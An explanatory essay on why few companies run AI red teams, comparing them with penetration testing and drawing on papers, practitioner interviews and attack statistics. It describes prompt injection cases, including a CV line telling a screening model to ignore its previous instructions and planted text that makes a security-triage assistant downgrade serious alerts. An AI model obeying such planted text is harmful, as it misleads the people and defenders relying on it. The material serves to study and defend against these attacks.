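# Why few companies have an AI red team: skills, incentives and the comparison with penetration testing

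## What penetration testing, application security and AI red teams are

In a penetration test, people attack a computer system for a limited time, with its owner's permission, to show which weaknesses a criminal could exploit and what the effects would be. Application security is the wider work of finding and preventing weaknesses in software while developers design, write and maintain it. Many companies pay for both. Far fewer have an AI red team, which attacks the company's machine learning systems, such as a model that screens loan applications or a chatbot that answers customers, and people disagree about why.

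A web shop might have a box where customers type an order number, and software that pastes whatever they type into a query in SQL, the language of most databases. A penetration tester types a fragment of SQL into the box instead. If the developers wrote the query carelessly, the database runs the fragment as a command and returns every customer's record. The tester copies a few rows as proof and reports the weakness. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly 30 years old. David C notes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the same flaw can also let an attacker alter the whole database or run code on its server. Good application security would have fixed the flaw before any tester arrived, through a coding rule that requires queries to keep the customer's text separate from the command and a scanning tool that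 flags code that breaks the rule.

A red team has a broader job. It imitates a real adversary to test an organisation's defences. Its members might ignore the order box and send an employee a fake email, or try to walk into the building. The blue team defends the system and fixes what the red team finds, and the exercise also tests whether the blue team notices the intrusion. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners reused the colours in the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began to send red teams against classified computer systems.

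### How a model learns, and how people attack it

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, but a machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples. To build a spam filter, developers collect thousands of emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. A training program then uses the model to predict a label for each email, measures the error, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce it. After enough rounds the model sorts new emails fairly well, though nobody wrote the rule it follows and the rule is hard to work out from its parameters. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, is trained in a similar way on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word.

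Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models and of defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, sort the attacks partly by whether they happen while the model is learning or after its release. The main ones are these:

- In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, as when a doctored stop sign passes for a speed limit sign.
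- In a poisoning attack, someone plants or changes training examples, or tampers with the model itself, so that it learns what the attacker wants.
- Model theft, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, means working out a model's design or parameters, often by sending it many queries.
- Extraction of training data means getting a generative model to reproduce material from its training, which may include private records.
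- Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

David C gives an example of prompt injection from recruitment. A company uses a language model to score CVs, and one candidate, without accessing the company's computers, hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A generative model can also answer the same input differently, so testers repeat an attack and report its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

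Several of these attacks require only the access an ordinary user has. Most AI products are also open to older kinds of attack on the servers and software around the model, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to conventional security. A penetration tester can therefore examine a chatbot's login page, servers and database and find them sound without testing the model.

### What people mean by AI red teaming

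An AI red team is a standing group inside a company that attacks the company's own AI systems. A company without one can hire another firm or independent researchers to run a test. Companies that don't develop models can still have AI systems worth attacking. In guidance from 2023, Microsoft distinguishes tests of a base model, such as GPT-4, from tests of the application around it. A firm that uses somebody else's model in its customer service is still responsible for the application.

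"AI red teaming" as an activity is a looser term. People use it for three different things.

Some people use "AI red team" to mean a group that attacks AI systems to find security flaws. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to “stress test” their systems* (2022) describes one such attack. Amanda Minnich, of Microsoft's AI red team, had to break into a Microsoft partner's complex machine learning system with only one block of code to go on. She tried to confuse the system with a single image, then with several, and finally gained control of it by replaying a sequence of images on a loop. Her colleague Ram Shankar Siva Kumar said the team also checks whether a model leaks private information, whether an outsider could steal it or reconstruct its training data, and whether the open-source software underneath has bugs.

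Others mean probing a model for harmful output, whether or not an attacker is involved. Google's fairness testers, whom Tech Brew described under the same heading as Minnich's team, would check whether an image classifier works equally well on different skin tones. By 2023 Microsoft was using "AI red teaming" as a broad term that covered stereotyping and the glorification of violence, including output that ordinary users encounter by accident. This work requires other kinds of expertise. When Microsoft combined its security testers with a group that studied harm to society, the enlarged team took on a linguist, a neuroscientist and a national security specialist, according to Ray in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*. The NIST glossary's definition of red teaming is broad enough to cover both kinds of work.

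The remaining use of the term is for attacking ordinary systems with AI. Majumdar and colleagues list "AI-Enhanced Red Teaming" among the newer methods of conventional security teams. These teams attack networks or websites and may know nothing about how to attack a model. Automated attacks on models can look similar. Microsoft's team, for example, uses language models to attack other language models, but that work belongs to an AI red team because the target is an AI system.

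All this makes AI red teams hard to count. A bank that says it does AI red teaming might have staff who attack its fraud model, a contractor who checks its chatbot for offensive replies, or a network tester who uses a language model to write scripts. Only the first would be an AI red team in the strict sense.

The people who do these jobs don't seem to overlap much either, judging by published papers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the 69 described a team exploiting an AI component. The papers on AI red teams all did, but none reported the scanning, vulnerability analysis and conventional exploitation that make up much of an ordinary engagement. Papers are a poor sample of what companies do, though, because much commercial testing is never published.

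### Code Red and the security development lifecycle

The nearest precedent for a company taking up neglected security work is Microsoft in the early 2000s. In July 2001 Steve Lipner, then its head of security response, took a 2 a.m. call about Code Red, a fast-spreading worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. The worm got in through Microsoft's web server software, which Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, attribute to an error in a single line of code that ran by default. The error allowed a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than the program has set aside memory for, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory, where the computer may run it as instructions.

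That December, Michael Howard, co-author of the handbook *Writing Secure Code*, explained such flaws to Bill Gates in a two-hour meeting and gave him the book. According to Howard's account in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Gates read it within days, and the meeting contributed to the "Trustworthy Computing" memo he sent to the company in January 2002. Development then stopped. Siva Kumar and colleagues date the halt to January and say it lasted two months. According to eWeek's timeline, more than 70 development teams left their projects for security training in February. Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice* also gives February, which seems more likely.

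The security development lifecycle, a set of security steps for each stage of making software, grew out of that stoppage, and early versions existed by late 2003. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, go through it stage by stage:

- At the start, a central security team assigns the product team an adviser.
- During design, the product team works out what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it, and what would prevent that.
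- While the programmers write code, they follow coding standards, review one another's work, and run tools that scan the code or feed it malformed input.
- Once the software is complete, everyone goes over the code again in a concentrated "security push".
- Before release, the central team, which is independent of the developers, decides whether the product is fit to ship. For a major version that review includes penetration testing.

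So the penetration test comes last, as a check on a great deal of earlier work. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that known vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. The figures come from Microsoft employees, and other things also changed between versions, but a 91% fall is hard to attribute to chance.

Lipner and Howard also complained that new computer science graduates generally lacked the training to design, write or test secure software. Microsoft responded by training the engineers it already had and requiring them to take a refresher every year. The skills shortage didn't stop the company once management had decided to act, but few companies have Microsoft's money.

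### The first company AI red teams

By 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft wanted to extend the lifecycle to machine learning, and they listed red teaming among the missing pieces. They wrote that Facebook was the first in industry to start an AI red team and that the area was unexplored for others.

The claim has little support. Its only citation is *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019), which describes a collection of about 5,000 real and manipulated videos for testing deepfake detectors. The paper lists the affiliation "AI Red Team, Facebook AI". This shows that the team existed by October 2019, but not when it began or whether it was the first.

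Microsoft's own account contradicts the claim. The company wrote in 2023, and again in 2025, that it had established an AI red team in 2018. Ray says Siva Kumar formed that team, yet he was also the lead author of the paper that credited Facebook. Perhaps the 2018 group began as a few security specialists whom he didn't yet consider an AI red team, though this is a guess. Tech Brew gives 2019 as the starting year for the teams at Microsoft, Meta (formerly Facebook) and Google. The first teams probably appeared in 2018 or 2019, at some of the world's largest technology companies.

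Which company had the first AI red team also depends on what counts as one. Cristian Canton Ferrer led Facebook's team in 2020. According to RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Cristian Canton*, the team worked on weaknesses from the use or misuse of AI, in connection with misinformation and election interference. That work is quite different from testing whether someone can steal a model or poison its training data. Microsoft's team began with conventional security experts. In 2025 it claimed to be one of the first teams to cover both security and responsible AI, which is more cautious than claiming to be the first and is probably fair.

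On either date, these teams are at most about eight years old. The security development lifecycle was about sixteen years old when Siva Kumar and colleagues cited 122 organisations that used it in some form. Companies copy security practices slowly, which may explain part of the present gap.

### Three explanations

Beyond delay, there are three main explanations for why so few companies have an AI red team.

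One possible obstacle is a shortage of skills, since the work needs people who understand both security and machine learning, and there may not be enough of them. If this is the main obstacle, companies should be trying to hire and failing. Jobs would stay unfilled, pay would rise, and firms that couldn't recruit would turn to outside testers. Training more people would then close much of the gap.

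If weak incentives explain why few companies have an AI red team, companies could find the people but prefer to have them build models. Managers can point to the revenue from a new feature, whereas thorough testing causes delays and often uncovers problems. Some of the harm from a bad model may also fall on customers or strangers, which gives the company less reason to pay to prevent it. Training more graduates would then do little to increase the number of red teams, though liability, regulation or pressure from large customers might increase it considerably.

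Companies may also judge the risk too small to justify paying for an AI red team, and they may be right. A chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's security, has a limited budget and many familiar attacks to defend against. If attacks on models seldom cause large losses, leaving the models untested is sensible, and companies would probably start testing after a serious loss, much as Microsoft did after Code Red. Siva Kumar and colleagues treat the risk of an attack as a matter of its impact and likelihood, and they recommend red teaming as a way to assess the likelihood, so a company that has never attacked its own models has to judge the risk without that evidence.

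Siva Kumar and colleagues found early signs of all three in interviews with 28 organisations. The three are hard to separate because each can cause the others. If companies think the risk is small, they advertise no jobs, so few people learn both fields. A company that later wants a team then finds nobody to hire. Its managers will correctly report a skills shortage, even though the shortage began with other companies' lack of interest.

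## How testing a machine learning system differs from testing ordinary software

The number of new people a company needs to test its AI depends partly on what its penetration testers can already do. They know how to agree on the limits of a test, work out what an attacker could reach, and show that a weakness matters. They have less practice attacking the model itself and using the statistics needed to report on such an attack.

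*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of a company whose security analysts have more alerts than they can read. The company gives them an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant summarises each alert, looks up related information on outside web pages, recommends a severity level and can update the ticket. Someone attacking the company's network wants the alert about the attack to go unread, so they plant text where the assistant will come across it, perhaps on a web page or in a file name. The text makes the assistant rate a serious alert as harmless.

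This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never types anything to the assistant. The attacker also hasn't breached a server, stolen a password or changed the model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues designed a test for this attack but report no trials, so the example can show how a test would run but not how often the attack would work.

### Scope and threat model

The scope of a conventional test lists the machines, applications, accounts and network addresses that testers may attack. Testers could check everything on such a list for the assistant and find nothing wrong. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore start from an operational objective, a result the system must preserve even under attack. For the assistant, the objective is that no serious incident is downgraded or closed without good evidence and an analyst's confirmation. An objective such as "the assistant should be trustworthy"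 would not work, because no test could show that the assistant had failed to meet it.

The objective also helps to separate security findings from the mistakes language models make without an attacker. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a behaviour as a penetration only if a realistic attacker causes it and it defeats an objective. A badly worded summary doesn't qualify, and neither does a wrong severity rating that no attacker induced.

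Permission is also more complicated. The client has to say whether testers may plant documents, file fake tickets or tamper with training data. If another firm supplies the model, its terms may also matter, and Sinha and colleagues note that leading AI providers' usage policies often don't protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

The next step is a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what access they have. For ordinary software, access mostly means a position on the network, an account and some privileges. For the assistant, the testers also have to ask who writes the text that reaches the model. The company's staff write the detection rules and response procedures, but strangers write the email headers, web addresses and outside web pages, and an intruder can choose a file name that later appears in a log. The testers can exclude an attacker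 who rewrites the model's parameters unless that attacker could get into the place where the company stores the model.

Penetration testers should find most of this familiar. Security specialists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority, and the assistant is a new example. If anything, AI specialists are weaker at this stage. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's content rules. Some of that research never specifies an attacker, and some puts great effort into extracting information that a web search would find.

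### Reconnaissance and exploitation

During reconnaissance, a conventional tester scans the network for running services, notes their versions and looks up the known flaws in each. That still works for the assistant's servers, but there is much less to look up about the model. The tester has to map what the assistant reads, which tools it can call and which parts of its output the analysts see, and then experiment to learn how it behaves.

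Sinha and colleagues explain why experiment matters more in testing machine learning systems. Vulnerabilities in ordinary software tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a failure to check an input, and programmers write source code so that other people can read it. A machine learning model may fail only in rare situations, and its developers often can't say why it failed. The contrast is only partial, since conventional testers also attack closed programs whose code they never see.

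The tester begins exploitation by establishing a baseline, giving the assistant a known serious alert with no planted text and checking that it recommends escalation. The tester then adds the text and runs the same alert again. Without a baseline, the tester could wrongly attribute a downgrade to the planted text, because the assistant might occasionally downgrade a serious alert without any attack. An SQL injection test hardly needs this step, because databases don't return customer records at random. The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues include a rating below the escalation threshold, a summary that leaves out signs of intrusion, and a recommendation to close the case despite the evidence.

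Finding text that successfully attacks a model is probably the least familiar part of the job, though it would take experiments to show whether it requires machine learning expertise. It's also only one kind of attack. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that a focus on prompts leaves out every AI system that isn't a language model. A bank's fraud model, for example, takes in numbers about transactions, and someone good at misleading chatbots may not know how to attack it.

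The tools are also less mature. Conventional testers have Kali Linux and Metasploit, two collections that let them use many tools together. Sinha and colleagues describe the open tools for attacking models as mostly research code that often isn't regularly maintained and doesn't account for most of the software around the model. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* catalogued 23 tools, 18 of which could test a model directly. The other five helped testers in other ways, such as by generating prompts. To test the assistant, a tester would probably have to write a program that plants the text, triggers the alert and reads the resulting ticket.

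### Evidence from repeated tries

An SQL injection that works today will normally work again tomorrow, but an AI assistant that triages security alerts might escalate the same alert nine times and downgrade it the tenth. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the pages the assistant retrieves can change between runs. One run therefore proves little, whether the attack succeeds or fails. The red team's report has to give the attack success rate, the number of tries, and the conditions, such as the model's version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved and the tools it could use.

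Suppose each try of an attack has the same chance *p* of working, independent of the other tries. The chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an attack works 2% of the time, ten tries give only an 18% chance of seeing it work. A 95% chance takes 149 tries, the point at which 0.98ⁿ falls below 0.05. A tester who stopped after ten would usually report that the attack doesn't work.

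The same formula shows that an attack that fails in all of 60 tries may still have a true success rate of nearly 5%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the solution of (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which is 4.9%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries, so it takes about 300 failures in a row to bring it down to 1%. A low success rate may be enough for an attacker. Someone who can plant text in 50 serious alerts, each with a 2% chance of being downgraded, has a 64% chance of hiding at least one.

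The calculation above assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose that one wording in 50 always works on the assistant and the other 49 never do. The average success rate is still 2%, but a tester who runs a single wording 150 times has only a 2% chance of seeing a success. Trying ten wordings 15 times each raises the chance to 18%. To reach the 95% calculated earlier, the tester needs about 150 different wordings.

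*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, notes that the usual confidence intervals are less reliable when attempts are related or cases differ. It also counts an adaptive, multi-step attack as one attempt, however many messages it takes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the chance of success vary between requests, and calculates the risk from repeated attempts at one request separately from the risk from attempts that each use a new request.

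Testers can remove some of the dependence by resetting the system. Failed exploits of ordinary software can leave a program in an unpredictable state, so *HAVE* (2026) restores a saved copy of the whole virtual machine before every try and reports the success rate with a confidence interval. A tester could likewise clear the assistant's memory and restore the ticket, although that wouldn't help with differences between wordings.

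Statistical findings aren't unique to AI. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) also evaluates a hardware attack statistically, counting an attempt as a success only if it recovers all 16 bytes of a secret key. But this is specialist work, and a penetration tester who spends most weeks on websites and office networks doesn't need it.

Many people who test language models also seem to skip the statistics. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, cites an earlier study which concluded that most such frameworks treat each run as an isolated event. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that an attack success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible. They add that the test inputs have to suit the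 application, so a rate from general prompts may mislead a bank about its chatbot. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) says testers have to establish that the attack success rate is a valid measurement before they use it to compare systems.

Scoring errors can also distort the measured success rate. If an attack works 2% of the time and the scorer marks 1% of the failures as successes, about a third of the reported successes are false. The assistant is easier to score than most systems because the ticket records the severity level, but an analyst has to judge whether a summary left out something important.

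### Repair, and flaws that nobody can patch

The assistant has no fix as dependable as the coding rule that prevents SQL injection. Its model receives the company's instructions and the attacker's text as one continuous text. Researchers have tried to separate the two by training models to rank instructions by source or by marking untrusted text. Allahbakhsh and colleagues judge that this separation is still fragile and hard to check when a system works through many steps.

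Other attacks on models have the same problem. Sinha and colleagues observe that researchers have spent more than a decade studying altered images that fool classifiers, with little progress on making the classifiers robust. They also give two examples from ordinary computing that have no general fix: Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. In such cases defenders block known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out, and add other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues advise treating an unpatchable AI flaw as a class and recording each particular attack as a separate vulnerability.

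For the assistant, Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest labelling outside content, limiting what the assistant can do to a ticket, comparing its summary with the original alert data, and requiring an analyst to confirm any downgrade. The confirmation requirement looks the most useful. If the ticketing software refuses every unconfirmed downgrade, the planted text can't change the severity level, even if it misleads the model. It is also an ordinary access rule that a conventional tester can check in an afternoon. It would still fail if the analyst saw only the assistant's misleading summary, so the analyst also needs the original data.

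Checking a repair to a model takes many more tries than checking a repair to ordinary software. Suppose an attack worked 30% of the time before a change and failed on all 20 tries afterwards. Its true success rate could still be almost 14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair has halved a 2% success rate, a tester needs about 2,300 independent tries before the repair and as many after it. The tester can automate these tries but still has to design them.

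Test results also go out of date, because a new model version, a reworded instruction or an extra tool can change how the assistant behaves. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend rerunning the attack scenarios after every such change. A company that buys one outside test a year would miss most of these changes, which is an argument for a standing AI red team, or at least for someone on staff who keeps the tests running.

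Flaws can also recur at other companies. Sinha and colleagues describe a way to extract training data that Nasr and colleagues reported to OpenAI. OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models that also had it.

### What published red-team papers cover

Sinha and colleagues compare AI and conventional red-team papers, dividing an engagement into stages much like those above. The 99 AI papers included neither scanning nor pre-engagement work, in which testers and client agree the scope and rules. None of the 69 conventional papers described an attack on an AI component. On that evidence, neither AI nor conventional red teams would have carried out the whole test of the assistant.

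The counts come from an earlier review, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published in 2025. Six of its seven authors also wrote the later paper, so the two papers form one piece of evidence. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, a slide deck from the same institute (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), repeats the review's main criticisms that red teaming for generative AI attacks the model instead of the system and has little connection to real harm.

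Adversa AI, a security vendor, summarizes the review in *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*. According to this summary, 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompts, and about 5% examined the document stores from which a system like the assistant retrieves text. Only eight papers reported responsible disclosure, which means telling the developer about a flaw before making it public. If these second-hand figures are right, most research on AI red teaming has little to do with the route the attacker takes in the assistant example.

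The absence of attacks on models in the conventional papers may simply reflect how the papers were sorted. A paper about a security team that attacked a model could easily be classed as an AI paper, which would leave almost no such attacks among the conventional ones. Sorting doesn't explain as easily why the AI papers leave out planning and scanning. Academics may omit these stages because they are dull, or because they never did them.

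### Where AI red teaming belongs

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming. Their main reason is that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the server, so a team that tests only one of these isn't imitating a real attacker. They also argue that cybersecurity already has things AI testing lacks, such as rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing flaws and shared tools, and that it has adapted to new technology before, with the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

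In *AI Red Teaming*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency places the practice within software testing methods that are more than four decades old, and urges evaluators to "avoid reinventing the wheel". In Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff of the company's AI red team points to cybersecurity's shared language for risk as a model for AI security.

Others want AI to have its own institutions. Sinha and colleagues cite proposals for a separate centre to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws and for separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. They also cite the worry that security's habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. *AI Red Teaming*, a Cloud Security Alliance report on a panel of practitioners, says that red teaming AI differs fundamentally from traditional security. Bajema (2024), in *How Red Teaming Goes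 Wrong in AI*, argues that the most advanced models require a range of strategies, not only a tool recycled from cybersecurity.

Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities of AI systems are not different in kind from those of other software, even if the systems themselves are. They argue that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and that only a combined team is likely to notice. That seems right for the assistant, where the danger comes from connecting an easily manipulated model to a ticketing system. It's less convincing for a chatbot that damages an ordinary user's mental health, because there is no attacker to imitate. Sinha and colleagues accept that such harms go beyond the usual concerns of security, and advise teams to consult psychologists or other specialists.

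The two sides are also partly arguing about different things, since a company could put its model testers in the security department while the industry runs a separate centre for disclosing AI flaws. The number of AI red teams depends more on whether a few specialists can join an existing security team, because a company then needs to hire far fewer people than if it has to build a separate department. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want to connect the two practices. In their scheme, a red-team scenario becomes a penetration-test finding once the testers show a realistic route for the attacker and an objective that the attack defeats.

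Majumdar and colleagues agree that testers look too narrowly at the model, but their remedy goes well beyond security. They see red teaming as a way for a whole organisation to question its assumptions, and complain that AI companies apply it only to things they have already built. They would apply it at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement, and include lawyers, managers and ethicists as well as engineers. For the assistant, such a team might ask at the outset whether a language model should rank alerts at all when attackers can write part of what it reads. A company that asked this early enough could avoid the problem with little effort.

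*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) supports the complaint about narrowness, finding that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, fit regulators' requirements or have caused public controversy. A wider definition of red teaming would address this, but it would make it harder to hire for the work and to know when a team has finished. A company might also discuss risks at length without anyone attacking the system.

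In a war game run by Walsh and colleagues, one team planned the defence of a swarm of surveillance drones that AI models help to control, and another planned attacks on the system as a whole. The defenders had failed to anticipate 11 of the 21 proposed attacks, and 10 would have succeeded at least partly. One successful plan exploited a rule that drones must investigate anything unclear, using ambiguous signals to lure a drone away from the real threat. A team that only typed prompts into a model would probably have missed this attack. However, the war game was a single exercise on paper, and some of the attacks would need a practical test.

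### The MITRE ATLAS and OWASP catalogues

Many penetration testers use ATT&CK, a catalogue of real attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE has since produced ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a top-ten list of risks for machine learning and another for applications that use language models. The language-model list includes prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. OWASP also has a guide to red teaming generative AI. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the guide recommends threat modelling as a key activity and refers readers to ATLAS.

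A conventional tester facing the assistant could learn from these catalogues that indirect prompt injection exists and that the assistant's power over tickets makes it worse. Allahbakhsh and colleagues find that the catalogues list techniques and risks but don't define when a change in a model's behaviour counts as a penetration. The tester also can't learn from a list of techniques which alerts matter to this company or how many tries are enough. The catalogues probably help most with the threat model and least with the evidence.

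### Skills the work needs

Allahbakhsh and colleagues name areas of expertise from cloud security to human factors, and few people are likely to have them all. Judging by what an ordinary engagement involves, penetration testers commonly have about half of the skills needed to test the assistant or a similar system.

| Skill | Use in a test of an AI system | Among penetration testers |
|---|---|---|
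| Agreeing scope, rules and legal permission | Settling whether testers may plant text or file fake tickets | Common |
| Threat modelling | Working out who can write text that the assistant reads | Common |
| Attacking servers, accounts and cloud services | Checking the conventional ways into the system | Common |
| Writing programs to automate an attack | Running the same alert hundreds of times | Common |
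| Explaining a finding and its effects to the client | Connecting the planted text to a missed intrusion | Common |
| Designing layers of protection around a flaw that will remain | Requiring an analyst to confirm each downgrade | Common |
| Misleading a language model through text | Finding wordings that change the severity rating | Rare |
| Attacking other kinds of model, or their training data | Testing an image classifier or a fraud model | Rare |
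| Designing trials and calculating uncertainty | Choosing the number of tries and wordings | Rare |
| Measuring a model's normal behaviour | Separating the effect of an attack from ordinary error | Rare |
| Knowledge of the field in which the system works | Judging whether a summary left out vital evidence | Common for security tools, rare for medicine or lending |

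## Interviews with the people who build and secure machine learning systems

Penetration testers may have about half the skills needed to test a model, but someone in the company still has to decide that the model needs testing. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have interviewed the developers and security staff who might suggest it. Their interviews help explain how a model ends up untested, including what people believed about attacks, whose job they thought security was, and what they were busy with instead. Because the samples are small and not random, they do not reliably show how many companies have untested models.

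### Who the researchers interviewed

For their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. In some small organisations, these were the same person. Eighteen organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten worked in cybersecurity, and the others ranged from healthcare and banking to publishing and food processing. None was a start-up, and all had fairly mature machine learning work and knew the security development lifecycle, so they were probably better prepared than most. The paper doesn't explain how Microsoft chose them.

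For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. They recruited through their own contacts and databases of start-ups, after two multinationals had turned them down. Each participant described a machine learning project, drew a diagram of its steps, from data to finished model, and marked where someone might attack it. The interviewers then presented some known attacks and asked how these would apply to the project. The paper dates the interviews to mid-2019 but also says they were held remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so 2020 seems more likely.

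Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, recruited participants through the freelancing site Upwork. They advertised the interview as a job, paid $89 for 90 minutes, and left security out of the advertisement so that it wouldn't attract people interested in the subject. Their 21 participants, including an acquaintance who took part in a pilot, were mostly data scientists and data engineers. The interviewers asked how they had learned their trade, how their teams worked and who handled security, and only then asked about attacks on models.

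Two similar studies from June 2026 interviewed developers of AI agents, systems built on language models that can use tools and carry out several steps on their own. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had already done some work on the risks of their agents. *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 28 independent developers in China, recruited mainly through social media, and excluded anyone who developed agents for a company. People who work alone can't have an AI red team, but they are a useful comparison because they have no security department to leave the work to.

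These researchers asked about attacks, defences and risks, not why companies had no AI red team, so any conclusion about red teams is an inference. Siva Kumar and colleagues came closest by asking whether organisations would assign staff to the problem. Only six of the 28 were ready to, and all six were large organisations or government bodies.

### What practitioners knew about attacks on models

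All 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst, who worried mainly about malware and fake emails aimed at particular employees, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organizations chose poisoning and six chose model theft. Only two chose evasion, which had been the focus of most academic research. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write offensive messages in 2016. One financial technology firm cited Tay when explaining its fear that someone could corrupt the advice its models gave customers.

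The paper's introduction puts the number of organisations that lacked the right tools to protect their models at 25 of 28, but its findings put it at 22 of 25, leaving out three government organisations that didn't answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction probably counts those three as lacking tools. The share is similar either way, at 89% with them and 88% without. A bigger problem is that a table lists the same 22 as not securing their machine learning systems at all, so the paper doesn't distinguish companies that try to protect their models with poor tools from those that don't try. The answers about the worst attack also add up to 29, though each respondent could choose only one, so it is best to treat the counts as approximate.

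Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners often confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One participant said an attacker would have to log in to the company's computer to carry out membership inference, which means querying a model to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Another said a poisoning attack would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although it could arrive in data that users upload. A third took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software library, but the interviewers meant a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model.

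The mistake matters because someone who thinks an attacker must break in first will conclude that good passwords and a secure server are enough. But most participants took a broader view than academics, who usually study a model by itself. They described their model as one step in a longer process, and some also described the surrounding system. Bieringer and colleagues leave open whether companies should treat the two kinds of security separately. If Sinha and colleagues are right that attackers take the easiest way in, it is better for a developer to think about both the cloud server and the model than about the model alone.

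Formal training made less difference than one might expect. A participant with no security training correctly explained that someone could steal the company's model by sending it 100,000 images, collecting the answers and training a copy on them. Another, who reported a high level of knowledge, seemed to think that poisoning affected only neural networks.

Nearly half of the 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed hadn't heard of adversarial machine learning. The researchers describe three barriers to defending a model, exposure, risk assessment and implementation, and this lack of awareness falls under exposure. Participants were always learning because the field changes quickly, but they learned what a project, a compliance rule or a degree required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had encountered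 the subject in master's courses, but none could describe a specific defence. Others had come across it by chance in podcasts or blog posts. Research papers covered it properly, but one participant guessed that only about one practitioner in ten could read them.

Only one participant, a data scientist who worked on military intelligence, had colleagues who specialised in the security of machine learning. Another's company held lunchtime talks to spread ideas between teams, but none had covered security. Some participants saw no reason to learn about machine learning security, and one considered computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields. People with a security background may be quicker to see the danger. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a questionnaire of 12 professionals in which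 concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

Certification doesn't necessarily help. An interviewee in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) complained that ISO 27001, a widely used standard for information security, doesn't address threats specific to AI. A company could therefore pass its audit, and its staff could complete all the required training, without anyone considering the model's security.

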